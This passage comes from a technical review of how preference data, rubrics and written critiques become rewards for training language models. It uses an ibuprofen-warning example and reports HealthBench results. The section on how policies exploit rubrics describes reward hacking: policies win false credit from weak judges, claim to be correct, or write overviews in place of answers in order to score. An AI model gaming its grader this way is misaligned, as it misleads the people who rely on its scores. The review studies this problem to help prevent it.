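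The method can also expose preferences that a developer wouldn't want a model to learn. Users of Chatbot Arena (also called LMArena) voted strongly against refusals, often in favour of toxic content. The researchers corrected the labels on such examples, and the resulting reward model did much better on safety with no loss in general performance.

Similar methods produce other kinds of readable summary. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis et al., 2025) compresses a set of preferences into written principles. *From Weights to Words* (2026) describes a method in which a language model suggests reasons for choosing each option, and the reasons are then grouped into a few named dimensions that people can read and edit.

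All of these methods depend on which responses people compared. If both responses in every pair mention the kidney risk, no number of choices can show that clinicians value the warning. Choices also can't separate features that always occur together. In the lawyers' comparisons, quality and length nearly always do, so a reward model could fit the choices almost equally well using either, and only the 300 reversed pairs distinguish the two. Short comments from the lawyers might have helped if they had noticed what swayed them.

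Correctness is especially hard to separate from the appearance of correctness. Li and colleagues scored answers to mathematics and logic questions on 12 qualities and found that correctness, completeness and plausibility best predicted people's choices. They define plausibility as sounding right "regardless of truth". Most of the scores came from AI judges and the rest from three of the researchers, so the exact order of the qualities is uncertain. Movva and colleagues left out questions with objectively correct answers, partly because embeddings are unlikely to capture whether an answer is true. Their results therefore give the least guidance on questions where an expert's knowledge matters most.

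#### What a model can learn but not list

A model may also learn something from choices that no list of reasons contains. Spangher and colleagues measured this on 42 tasks, such as predicting which papers win prizes, which code changes a project accepts and which stories readers vote for. One model received only scores on written criteria. Algorithms had found these criteria in the data, and a language model had applied them. Another model also read the texts and learned directly from the outcomes. The researchers call the difference in performance between the two models the *articulability gap*.

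For readers' votes on short stories, the criteria model scored 0.665 and the full model 0.792, on a scale where chance is 0.5. The criteria captured 57% of the full model's improvement over chance. In software, mathematics, journalism and law, the share was generally 85% or more. Better judges, better wording and more criteria didn't close the gap.

The researchers found the smallest gaps in selections by editors and prize juries, and the largest in votes by large communities. If tacit expertise were the main cause of the gaps, the opposite should hold, because expert choices would be the hardest to put into words. For academic papers, written criteria captured 64% of what the full model could predict about prizes, 61% about acceptance and 58% about citations. Gaps also tended to be larger where more people took part in each decision.

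Spangher and colleagues connect this to the sociologist Harry Collins's idea of *collective* tacit knowledge, which a group holds as shared norms and newcomers learn by taking part. In their example from food safety, inspectors who applied the same written code to identical conditions disagreed 60% of the time. Reviewing one another's work reduced the disagreement, but adding more rules did not.

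The researchers don't claim that the gap is tacit knowledge. The criteria came from algorithms, so a small gap doesn't show that the experts could have stated them. A large gap may partly reflect what a language model can't yet detect. When two people read texts that the full model rated much higher than the criteria did, they could often name what the texts had in common, such as clear writing, a twist or a new idea, but these qualities are hard to define well enough for a model to score.

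Even a full set of scores on named criteria may not determine an expert's overall verdict. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) reports that in real evaluation data, any formula based on the criteria scores leaves much of the variation in overall judgments unexplained. Some of that variation could be expertise the criteria miss, and some could be inconsistency, which repeated judgments would help measure.

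Recovering one person's reasons is harder than recovering a group's. Chen and colleagues found stable differences in how much individuals cared about features such as length, but participants had a median of only six conversations each, too few to estimate those differences well. Using personal information improved predictions of people's choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of what everyone had in common improved them by 1.11. A developer with only a few dozen judgments from each clinician will probably learn what clinicians generally want long before learning what makes any one of them a better judge than the rest.

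## Rubrics and attribute scores as rewards

A developer can ask for separate judgments about an answer and combine them into a reward, instead of inferring a clinician's reasons from her choices. The judgments can cover particular stretches of text, general qualities such as accuracy, or criteria written for a single prompt.

### Scoring qualities and marking text

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes UltraFeedback, a 2023 method in which an AI judge rates each response from 1 to 5 on instruction following, helpfulness, truthfulness and honesty, then averages the four ratings. An average can hide a serious fault. A fluent answer that invents a drug dose might get 1 for truthfulness and 5 on the other three attributes, which averages 4, the same as an answer that gets 4 on all of them.

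A rating of the whole response also doesn't show where the fault is. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023), Wu, Hu and colleagues had annotators mark text that was irrelevant or factually wrong. They trained a separate reward model for each kind of error and applied the reward at the relevant stretch of text, so the policy could learn which sentence was at fault. But an annotator can't highlight a missing kidney warning, so omissions still needed a judgment of the whole response.

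### A rubric for the ibuprofen question

Suppose that Answer A, the warm one, also suggests heat and stretching and explains when back pain needs a doctor, while the curt Answer B gives only the kidney warning. A short rubric might grade them like this:

| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns that ibuprofen with an ACE inhibitor can harm the kidneys | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Suggests another way to ease the pain | 3 | 3 | 0 |
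| Explains when back pain needs a doctor | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Is friendly and easy to follow | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| **Total** | **12** | **7** | **5** |
| **Reward** | | **0.58** | **0.42** |

A wins, although the clinician chose B and the warning is worth more than any other criterion. A's three smaller merits add up to 7 points, so B wins only if the warning is worth more than 7. If the warning is worth 10 points, B wins by 0.59 to 0.41.

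The reward is still a single number, and someone still has to decide how much friendliness a warning is worth, but people can see how the number was calculated. If A wins, the hospital can find the reason in the table, change the 5 to a 10 and regrade its stored answers without collecting new comparisons.

Adding up points with positive weights also guarantees that a response scores higher than another if it meets every criterion the other meets and at least one more. A learned reward doesn't guarantee this, and Hollender and Kraiczy showed that one can fail this kind of test.

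But dividing a rubric score by the total possible points gives a perfect answer to any prompt a reward of 1. The rewards therefore can't reflect that a kidney warning in one answer matters more than a warm closing line in another, such as a letter to an employer, so Whitfill and Slocum's objection to rankings applies here too.

### How a rubric becomes a reward

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used this approach to train models in medicine and science, with about 20,000 prompts in each field.

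1. **Write the criteria.** A language model (GPT-4o for medicine, o3-mini for science) read each question with a reference answer and wrote a rubric, with 7.5 criteria on average. It labelled each criterion essential, important, optional or a pitfall, meaning a mistake to avoid.
2. **Grade the responses.** The policy, Qwen2.5-7B, wrote 16 responses to each prompt, and GPT-4o-mini judged them.
3. **Combine the grades.** In the explicit version, the judge answered yes or no for each criterion. A formula added up the weights of those the response met (1 for essential, 0.7 for important, 0.3 for optional and 0.9 for an avoided pitfall) and divided by the total weight. In the implicit version, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one rating from 1 to 10.
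4. **Train the policy.** GRPO made the higher-scoring responses in each group more likely.

Experts contributed only through the reference answers, some of which came from stronger models. Errors in the questions could also end up in the rubrics. One chemistry question asks how "immulcifiers", apparently a garbled form of "emulsifiers", affect solubility. The rubric gives 4 of its 24 points for explaining what they do, so a response that pointed out the mistake might score lower than one that treated the term as real.

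With the explicit weights, the wrong ibuprofen answer could also win. If the warning is labeled essential, the two pieces of advice important and friendliness optional, A wins by 0.63 to 0.37. Adding a pitfall for the same danger, "avoids implying that the combination is safe", lets B win by 0.53 to 0.47, so the result depends on whether the rubric covers that danger twice.

#### Results in medicine and science

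The implicit version did best overall. Gunjal and colleagues compared it with training in which the judge rated responses from 1 to 10 without a rubric or a reference answer. In relative terms, the rubric raised scores by up to 31% on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, and up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. GPT-4o-mini was the judge both in training and on HealthBench, so the policy may have partly learned what that judge rewards. The smaller gain on GPQA-Diamond is easier to trust because that test has an answer key.

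In another experiment, the researchers trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others.

| What the judge used during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| No rubric or reference answer | 23.9% |
| Reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |
| Rubric a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

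A reference answer or a rubric alone added about 8 points, and the two together added 12. Physicians' rubrics did no better than those a model wrote from reference answers. Expertise was still necessary, because the model got its expert knowledge from the reference answers.

Generic rubrics, which apply one fixed list of criteria to every prompt, did worse. Gunjal and colleagues found that criteria such as being concise and containing correct information missed what each question required. Everything in Answer A could be correct, and a judge using that list would have no particular reason to look for a kidney warning.

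The weights seemed to matter little. Removing the importance labels raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%, and removing the pitfalls left it unchanged, but keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%. Weights change which response scores higher only when each response is better on different criteria, as with A and B, and such cases may have been uncommon in this data. The researchers also suspect that the pitfalls were poor, because a model may struggle to predict which mistakes a policy will make.

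### HealthBench and its physician-written criteria

OpenAI built HealthBench with 262 physicians from 60 countries. The benchmark has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria, according to *Dissecting HealthBench*. *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) describes the scoring rule. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. A response's score is the sum of the points for the criteria it meets, divided by the total points of all the positive criteria. Negative scores become 0.

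One of their examples concerns a patient with haemophilia whose blood pressure is falling after a bleed. The rubric gives 10 points for telling the user to call for help in the first sentence or two, 7 for mentioning fluids and 8 for specific doses of clotting factor. It subtracts 10 for failing to direct the user to emergency help. A response that mentions fluids but gives no doses and never tells the user to call for help gets −3 out of 25, which becomes 0. Leaving out the call for help lowers the score by 20 points, so a response that did everything else right would get only 5 out of 25, or 0.2.

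This is one way to stop small merits from outweighing a dangerous omission. But all responses with negative totals get the same reward, so the policy can't learn that some are worse than others.

*GAPS* (2025), which proposes a rival medical benchmark, objects that HealthBench assigns points without a transparent rationale. It is hard to see why doses should be worth 8 points and fluids 7. *GAPS* instead derives its criteria from clinical guidelines, so each one has a source, but this approach would presumably work less well where no guideline exists.

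Breaking a judgment into yes-or-no questions doesn't make experts agree either. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 physician judgments on 34 shared criteria. The physicians grading a response, usually two, disagreed about whether it met a criterion in 22.5% of cases. Physicians said yes 77% of the time overall, and two people saying yes at random at that rate would disagree about 35% of the time. The physicians therefore agreed more often than chance would predict, but not much more.

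Differences in how strict physicians were explained only 2.4% of the variation. The odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high when a prompt lacked context or had ambiguous wording, but real medical uncertainty made no difference. For the ibuprofen question, finding out whether the patient has kidney disease might therefore increase agreement more than rewording the rubric, although Borgohain and Mariathas note that such gaps explain only about 3% of the variation.

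The choice of AI judge can also change the scores a lot. When *MeditronFO* (2026) graded gpt-oss-120b with Qwen3-30B-A3B as the judge, the model scored 16.3 points higher than in OpenAI's published results on the full test, and 27.4 points higher on the hardest questions.

### Checklists compared with reward models

Viswanathan and colleagues compared rubrics with reward models. For each of 130,000 instructions, small models wrote responses of varying quality. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, turned the possible failures of these responses into a weighted checklist of yes-or-no questions. It then scored new responses 25 times on each question, from 0 to 100, and the researchers averaged the scores. Short programs helped check exact requirements, such as whether a text contains a certain word.

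The researchers used the weighted scores to decide which of two responses was better. They kept the 40% of pairs whose responses differed most on at least one question and trained on them with DPO, but the policy learned only which response was better. For comparison, they also used reward models to choose the better response.

| Training of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
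|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Skywork reward model | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| ArmoRM reward model | 70.4 | 50.8 | 37.6 |
| Checklists | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

FollowBench measures how often a response meets every constraint in an instruction, while the other two tests cover general requests. Checklists were the only method that improved the model on all five benchmarks in the study. But the paper's title is too strong, since the Skywork model did better on both general tests, and much better on AlpacaEval.

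Reward models were also better at predicting which response people prefer. On the safety part of RewardBench, the checklists picked the right response 71.4% of the time, compared with 93.0% for the Skywork reward model. This is probably because the checklists cover what the instruction requires, and a user with a dangerous request doesn't ask for a refusal.

### Combining rubrics with comparisons

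*Pairwise rubrics* compare two responses on each criterion, which helps to avoid the many ties that the lawyers' rubrics produced in *JudgmentBench*.

Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Rubric System*, have an AI judge read two responses, describe how they differ and write weighted criteria for those differences. On each criterion, the judge gives a score from −2 (much worse) to +2 (much better). A formula outside the judge then takes the weighted average. For B compared with A, the result might be:

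| Criterion | Weight | B compared with A |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney warning | 5 | +2 |
| Practical advice for the back | 3 | −1 |
| Tone | 2 | −2 |

The score is (5 × 2 − 3 × 1 − 2 × 2)/10, or +0.3, so B wins. The warning has half the total weight. Giving it half the weight in the first rubric, which took 7 points, produced a tie. B wins here because the judge can record that it is *much* better on the warning and only slightly worse on practical advice.

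Instead of comparing every pair of responses in a group, the researchers pick one response at random and compare the others with it. Separate checks cover anything a program can verify, such as a word limit.

The judge follows a *meta-rubric*, a set of written principles about which criteria to use and which failures are unacceptable. This resembles older methods such as *Constitutional AI*, in which an AI judge applies general principles directly. To improve the principles, Jia and colleagues added, deleted and modified them, and kept the versions that best predicted people's choices on about 2,000 pairs. Human comparisons thus shape the principles, which people can still read and edit. The method beat strong open reward models on four benchmarks, including RewardBench 2.

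However, criteria based on differences can miss flaws that both answers share. If both omit the kidney warning, the judge has no difference to describe and may not notice the omission unless the meta-rubric includes an instruction to look for it.

Other developers derive rubrics from preference data. A language model proposes criteria that would explain people's choices, such as "mentions the interaction with blood-pressure tablets", and the developer keeps those that also predict other choices. Jia and colleagues object that these criteria can reflect the annotators' biases. If annotators favour long answers, "covers the topic thoroughly" will predict their choices well and seem like a reasonable standard.

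Moonshot combined the formats differently for its model Kimi K2. *How Kimi K2 RL'ed Qualitative Data to Write Better* (2025) explains that Moonshot first trained the model on preference data so it could judge, then had it compare pairs of its own responses using written rubrics.

### How policies exploit rubrics

A policy can score higher on a rubric without improving, which is a form of overoptimisation. This can happen because the judge gives credit for criteria that a response doesn't meet, or because the rubric omits something important.

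To separate these causes, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific rubrics with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then checked the grading. At each stage, the researchers took the criteria for which the policy had just started to earn credit and measured how many all three panel models rejected.

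With the weak judge, the share of false credits rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. On HealthBench, the medical policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with the stronger judge kept improving. Gunjal and colleagues also used GPT-4o-mini as their judge, which is another reason for caution about their 31%.

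The false credits fell into three groups of similar size. Take the criterion "warns about the kidneys and tells the patient to ask a pharmacist":

- **Partial credit (36.0%).** The response does only one of the two things.
- **Reading between the lines (34.6%).** The response says to be careful with painkillers, and the judge assumes that this covers the kidneys.
- **Loose matching (29.4%).** The response mentions that drinking water is good for the kidneys, and the judge accepts that as the warning.

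The proportions of each type of error were nearly the same for both judges, although the weak judge made about seven times as many errors. Writing one requirement per criterion should prevent much of the partial credit, but the other errors depend on how carefully the judge reads.

#### When the rubric leaves something out

A stronger judge still can't apply criteria that the rubric leaves out. Mahmoud and colleagues found that even after training with the stronger judge, AI judges with the rubric preferred the trained model, while AI judges without it preferred the original. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) reports that the trained model won on 85.8% of prompts with the rubric, but the original won on 78.4% without it. Completeness improved, while factual correctness, conciseness and overall quality declined.

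In that case, 90.2% of the rubric weight rewarded a response for including something. A policy can earn such points by adding more claims, and it loses few if some of them are wrong or irrelevant. HealthBench's criteria are more balanced. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used them to grade Google's AI Overviews, and about 30% of the criteria described content to avoid. The drop in factual correctness is hard to excuse, although the judges without a rubric were also language models, so their verdict doesn't prove that the original model was better.

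Policies also learn cruder tricks. Viswanathan and colleagues saw early models write an overview of a response instead of the response itself, so they added a requirement to every checklist that the answer address the request directly. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes responses that earned credit by claiming to be correct. At one point in training, all eight responses got full marks on 41.2% of prompts, so GRPO could learn nothing more from the rubric on those prompts. One of the paper's remedies requires the judge to quote the text that meets each criterion.

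Developers can also repair faulty criteria before training, as *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes, or randomly leave out some criteria at each step, as in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), so that the rubric keeps changing. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest a test for when to stop training. The policy writes responses with the rubric in its prompt, and the developer measures how likely it would have been to write them without the rubric. That likelihood closely tracked the panel's scores, and with the weak judge it stopped improving partway through training, while the judge's scores were still rising.

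### When AI judges prefer machine writing

*Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues), published by Meta in September 2026, gives evidence that AI judges can undervalue expert writing. The researchers removed a section, such as the introduction, from a published computer science paper and had Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.6 write a replacement of similar length. When the same two models judged which version was better, they chose the machine-written one in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases, depending on which model wrote and which judged. When they graded with rubrics that GPT-5.6 had helped design, the machine-written version won every time.

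Those rubrics listed the claims and results that a section should contain. Models scored well by summarizing the whole paper in each section, while human authors lost points for details they had left out on purpose.

To fix this, Meta rewrote the instructions for producing rubrics until the expert originals scored higher than the machine versions. The resulting rubrics rewarded selectivity and concision. Meta then trained Qwen3.5-27B on the new rubrics, found the faults that remained, and repeated the process. On the least favourable of three sets of rubrics, the model's score rose from 8.1 to 9.6, on a scale where the human originals score 10. The same method worked less well for Wikipedia articles, where the score rose only from 2.7 to 4.0.

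The results also show how easily a policy can overfit a rubric. After the first round of training, the model scored 11.0 on the rubrics it had trained on, higher than the human authors, but its score on the next set of rubrics fell from 10.4 to 7.0. In a short-story version of the experiment, training on the rubric raised the average sentence length from 13 words to 27, compared with 17 in the human originals. Adding a reward computed from such measurements reduced the average to 20.

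Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026) reports that Jason Weston, one of the researchers, announced the work by saying "we've solved the AI slop problem". The article reports 38 human judgments in support of that claim. In 18, the researchers compared sections written for their own papers and preferred the trained model's version to the untrained model's 16 times. In the other 20, they compared story continuations and preferred the trained model's 19 times.

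The comparisons were blind, and the margins are large enough that the training probably improved the writing. But none of the 38 compared a machine-written text with the human original, so no expert compared the originals with the versions that the AI judges preferred. The method assumes that the expert originals are better. Meta supports this only indirectly, by showing that well-written papers outscore GPT-5.6 on its rubrics by a wider margin than weak papers do.

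## Written critiques and corrections as training signals

A critique addresses what a response actually contains, while a rubric lists what a good answer needs and is written before anyone has read the response. A clinician writing a critique can therefore object to an invented dose that no rubric anticipated, and can explain how to fix it. But reinforcement learning needs a numerical reward, and a developer who turns her comment into a score discards most of its content.

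In a survey, Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, sort training methods by how far they compress language. At one extreme, the model trains with the full critique in front of it. At the other, it trains on a preference that records only the winner. Here is how four methods that keep some of the words would use the clinician's comment on the ibuprofen answers:

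| Method | What the developer starts with | What a model learns to write |
|---|---|---|
| Add a rationale | B beat A, "because it warns about the kidneys" | Answers more like B, and the reason B won |
| Train on a rewrite | Answer A, and "you left out the kidney risk" | Answer A with the warning added |
| Predict the critique | Answer A, and "you left out the kidney risk" | The comment itself |
| Teach a judge | B beat A, "because it warns about the kidneys" | A verdict for B that cites the warning |

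### Adding reasons to preference data

Just, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, gave DPO a second task. As well as learning from the preference, the policy trains to write the rationale when it sees both responses and knows which one won:

loss = DPO loss − γ × log π(rationale | prompt, winner, loser)

The weight γ on the rationale loss matters a lot because a rationale contains many tokens. If each token in a 60-token rationale has a probability of one half, the rationale adds about 42 to the loss at γ = 1, while a preference that the model already predicts with 73% confidence adds 0.31. With a large γ, the policy would mostly learn to write explanations.

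The resulting policy answers prompts in the normal way, without giving a rationale. The preference still affects training through DPO's implied scores, but the rationale never becomes a score. It influences the policy only through what the policy learns about good answers by learning to explain them.

Just and colleagues used language models rather than people to write these rationales. They prompted models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, usually the same Mistral model they were about to train, to explain choices already in the data. On one of their two datasets, plain DPO needed about 9,000 pairs before its responses beat those of the supervised fine-tuned model 60% of the time, with GPT-4o as the judge. With rationales, 3,000 pairs were enough to reach the same win rate, and more data raised it above 66%.

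Some of that gain may come from a few simple lessons. The responses from plain DPO were more than five times as long on that dataset, and the researchers noticed that responses got shorter when the rationales mentioned conciseness. General rationales, which praised qualities such as clarity, also worked faster than detailed ones, so the clinician's reason, which is about a particular pair of drugs, may help less.

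The content of the rationales mattered. When the researchers shuffled them so that each one explained a different pair, the resulting model won less than 1% of comparisons against one trained on the originals. When they reversed the rationales' meaning, the model won 10%. But a model wrote the rationales to explain choices it hadn't made, so it could only supply plausible reasons. The study therefore shows that explanations can make training more efficient, but not what an annotator's real reasons would add.

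Just and colleagues also derive a tighter bound on prediction error for training with rationales. The bound is for a model that reads the rationale before predicting which response is preferred, but their policy has to write the rationale, so the theory doesn't quite cover the method.

### Training on the rewrite

A critique often implies a better answer, and a model can imitate that answer without a reward. Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, did this with summaries of Reddit posts:

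1. A model writes a summary, and an annotator describes its most important shortcoming.
2. The model reads the post, the summary and the comment, then writes five new versions.
3. A language model estimates how likely it is that each version improves on the original in the way the comment asked. The researchers keep the version with the highest probability.
4. A model trains to write that version from the post alone.

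The only scalar is the probability in step 3, which is used to select a correction and then discarded. The model in step 4 receives that correction but not the comment that gave the reason for it.

With 5,000 posts, the trained model's summaries beat human-written ones 31.3% of the time. Training directly on the annotators' own summaries gave 28.9%, a difference within the margin of error. A reward model trained on comparisons did better than either when it picked the best of 64 summaries from an existing model. Combining the trained model with the reward model gave 50.8%, about level with the human writers. This is fairly good evidence that models learn different things from comments and comparisons, although the last figure comes from a separate evaluation.

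The comments helped less than one might hope. When the model rewrote its summaries without a comment, people preferred the new version 59.4% of the time. A comment raised this to 63.9%, and having a language model select among five versions raised it to 69.1%. The selected version fixed the annotator's main complaint in 57.4% of cases, compared with 30.8% for rewriting without the comment. Choosing the longest version beat a random choice 65% of the time, while the language model's selection did so 56% of the time. These are GPT-3 models, and today's would surely follow a comment more reliably.

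#### When people write the corrections

In *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), people wrote both the comments and the edits. NVIDIA used more than 7,000 annotators from over 80 countries, and those who worked on science or code needed relevant qualifications. Three to five annotators each wrote a comment of 2 to 10 sentences on each response, and a separate group edited responses to address the comments. The released data has comments on 81,642 responses and edits of 14,461.

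NVIDIA trained one model to write critiques of responses and another to make the edits. After deployment, a third model drafts an answer to a user's question, and the other two critique and revise it. The critiques stay in words throughout, but each had to open with a fixed phrase rating the response from "not" to "perfectly" helpful, and NVIDIA used those ratings to decide which critiques to keep.

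At first, the editing model often copied the original text unchanged. Human editors leave most of a text alone, so a model trained to predict their edits token by token can do well by copying. Training on corrections alone did not prevent this, so NVIDIA added pairwise comparisons in which a proper edit beat an unchanged copy.

#### Learning from a second attempt

*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines rewriting with reinforcement learning. The policy answers a question, receives a critique and answers again. In the paper's method called self-distillation, training then makes the policy more likely to give the second answer on its first attempt, with no critique in the prompt.

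Song and colleagues calculate the advantage of a second answer, written after the policy reads a critique, by subtracting the average reward of the first attempts. Suppose the policy attempts a puzzle four times and gets it right once, for an average reward of 0.25, then gets all four right after reading the critiques. GRPO would normally compare the second answers with one another. Since all of them score 1, every advantage would be zero, and the policy would learn nothing from the critiques even though they worked. Subtracting the first-attempt average instead gives each second answer an advantage of 0.75.

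The critique affects which answer the policy writes, but training still needs a scalar reward to set how strongly to reinforce that answer. For puzzles and mathematics, the reward can come from an automatic check, but for the creative writing tasks it came from an AI judge.

### Predicting the critique

Song and colleagues' other method treats the critique as text worth learning. The policy sees a question and its own attempt, and trains to predict what the critic wrote:

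loss = −log π(critique | question, attempt)

Training adds this loss, weighted, to the usual reward objective. It uses every word of the critique and never converts the critique into a score.

Written critiques help most when every answer in a group fails, because GRPO then has no learning signal, while a critique of a failed program still describes what went wrong. In *RL with Learnable Textual Feedback*, Singh, Sredharan and colleagues (2026) found that 74% of groups gave no signal in a small coding test with a 1-billion-parameter model. A policy that has learned to predict critiques can also criticise its own drafts after deployment, though in Song and colleagues' tests the benefit levelled off after a few rounds.

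The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and measured its first answers, given without any critique. The puzzle and mathematics results are percentages, and AI judges scored the writing out of 10.

| Test | Reward only | Critiques in the prompt during training | Self-distillation | Predicting the critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic) | 37.3 | 35.2 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
| Shortest Path | 38.5 | 38.4 | 83.0 | 90.5 |
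| Binary Matrix | 12.5 | 95.0 | 97.6 | 97.8 |
| MATH500, after training on DeepMath | 55.8 | 57.8 | 59.8 | 63.6 |
| LitBench (stories) | 6.8 | 6.4 | 8.8 | 8.4 |
| WritingBench | 5.9 | 6.3 | 6.7 | 6.4 |

In the second column, the policy earned rewards for both attempts but had no special training to learn from the critiques. Its first answers mostly did not improve, though Binary Matrix was a clear exception. The gains from the two new methods are very large on puzzles and much smaller on mathematics and WritingBench, where the test questions differed more from the training questions.

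The critic was Qwen3-235B, which has roughly thirty times as many parameters as the model it was helping. A critic that can solve a puzzle may give away part of the solution, in which case the smaller model is partly learning from a stronger model's answers. To check that the words of the critiques mattered, Song and colleagues replaced each critique with a bare statement that the answer was correct or incorrect, and self-distillation did worse. But that test can't show whether the critiques helped by diagnosing errors or by hinting at solutions, and the experiments used no human comments.

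#### Correct but useless

A critique can be accurate without helping the model that receives it. Singh and colleagues therefore train the critic along with the policy. The critic comments on the policy's first attempt, the policy revises it, and the critic earns a reward of 1 if the revised answer is correct. This reward is a scalar measure of how useful the written critique was.

On MATH-500, 1-billion-parameter models scored 36.6% with ordinary reinforcement learning, 39.6% with a fixed critic added, and 46.6% when the critic was also trained. The fair comparison is between the fixed and trained critics, because the policy gets a second attempt in both cases. The method needs answers that a program can check, and a critic could presumably earn the reward by solving the problem itself and stating the answer. A clinician's comment has no such automatic check, and part of its value is that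 a person can judge whether it's true.

### Right choices with wrong reasons

Developers can also use the reasons people give to train the judge instead of the policy. A *generative reward model* is an AI judge that writes a critique of two responses before choosing between them. Its training usually rewards only the choice. Rewarding only the final answer works well enough in mathematics, because a model rarely reaches the right answer through bad reasoning. But a judge that guesses between two responses is right half the time, and training then reinforces whatever reasons it gave.

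Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, measured how often a model judge picks the right response but gives a critique that doesn't match the human one. They used the HelpSteer3 preference data, in which annotators explained each choice in a sentence or two. When the judge picked the right response, its critique failed to match 26.1% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44.2% for a specialised 7-billion-parameter judge. These are 2025 models, and newer ones may do better.

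A judge's reasons can differ from the clinician's and still be sound. The clinician may choose B for its kidney warning while the judge chooses it because A's stretching advice could aggravate an injury. To test the measure, the researchers labelled 49 critiques by hand. Gemini compared the judge's reasoning with the human critique and gave the correct verdict on 45. The smaller GPT-5 mini was right only 49% of the time when it had to decide without a human critique whether the judge's reasoning was sound, but 86% of the time when it compared main points with the human critique. The sample is tiny, but the results suggest that the annotators' sentences contain information a model can't easily supply.

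#### From a sentence to a bonus

GPT-5 mini extracts the main points from the judge's and the human's critiques and computes an F1 score, which is high only if the judge makes most of the human's points and few others. The judge's training reward is 0 for a wrong choice and 1 for a right choice, and a right choice also gets a bonus if the F1 score is above 0.5.

Suppose the clinician's main points were the kidney warning and a missing question about dose. A judge that mentions only the warning scores 0.67 and earns the bonus. One that mentions the warning and two points of its own scores 0.4 and does not earn it. The penalty for extra points is necessary because judges rewarded only for covering the human's points learned to list as many criticisms as possible.

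This method therefore reduces the clinician's sentence to a yes or no and keeps less of its content than any method that trains on text directly. The sentence still affects how the judge writes. Judges trained this way used words such as "incorrect" and "unusable" more often, while judges trained only on choices favoured "comprehensive" and "clear".

The bonus also improved the judges' choices. A 7-billion-parameter judge trained with it averaged 63.4% over seven benchmarks, compared with 61.6% for one trained on the same data without it. (The paper reports 64.8% for the first figure, but the seven scores it lists average 63.4%.) A policy trained with the improved judge won 52.3% of comparisons against a policy trained with the other judge and lost 39.4%, averaged over four AI judges. The winning policy's responses were shorter, so length doesn't explain the difference.

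#### Data without critiques

Most preference datasets don't include reasons for the preferences. The training set had 164,000 pairs, and only those from HelpSteer3 had human critiques. Giving the bonus only on those pairs was worse than giving no bonus, probably because critiques of the same quality then earned different rewards depending on whether the pair had a human critique.

Their solution is a second model, the MetaRM, which reads the prompt, the two responses and the judge's critique, and predicts the reward that comparison with a human critique would have produced. On pairs without a human critique, the judge receives this prediction as its bonus. The judge's style changes during training, so the researchers keep updating the MetaRM on the HelpSteer3 pairs. A version they left fixed became less accurate. With the updated MetaRM, the judge did about as well as one trained with human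 critiques for every pair, at least when all the data was of the same kind.

This adds another learned score. The MetaRM can identify a good critique, but it can't determine what the clinician would have objected to in a response she never read.

### Learning from a one-sentence reason

*Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, September 2026) describes a training method that does not use a scalar. The same model acts as student and teacher. The student judges two responses as usual, while the teacher also has the annotator's rationale in its prompt. At every token the student writes, training moves the student's next-token probabilities towards the teacher's.

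The effect is strongest where the judge names its criteria. In one example, the student had a probability of 0.83 of judging a story mainly on originality. The annotator had mentioned "factually verifiable" details, so the teacher favoured words such as "correctness" and "fidelity". Names of criteria made up 0.4% of the tokens but accounted for 11.1% of the total difference between teacher and student. A reward for the final verdict would have treated all the tokens alike.

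The rationale makes the teacher more certain than the student at some tokens and less certain at others. Hong and colleagues suspect that a very certain teacher encourages the student to memorise particular words, so they mask (ignore) the 70% of tokens where the rationale increased certainty most or reduced it least. The table shows accuracy for judges based on a 30-billion-parameter model.

| Test | Trained on verdicts | Trained on rationales | Rationales with masking |
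|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 74.1 | 76.7 | 80.5 |
| Factuality | 71.8 | 78.5 | 79.2 |
| Focus | 80.0 | 86.3 | 85.7 |
| Mathematics (RewardBench 2) | 87.4 | 81.4 | 84.2 |
| Safety (RewardBench 2) | 92.4 | 87.3 | 88.4 |
| Average over both benchmarks | 80.3 | 80.2 | 82.5 |

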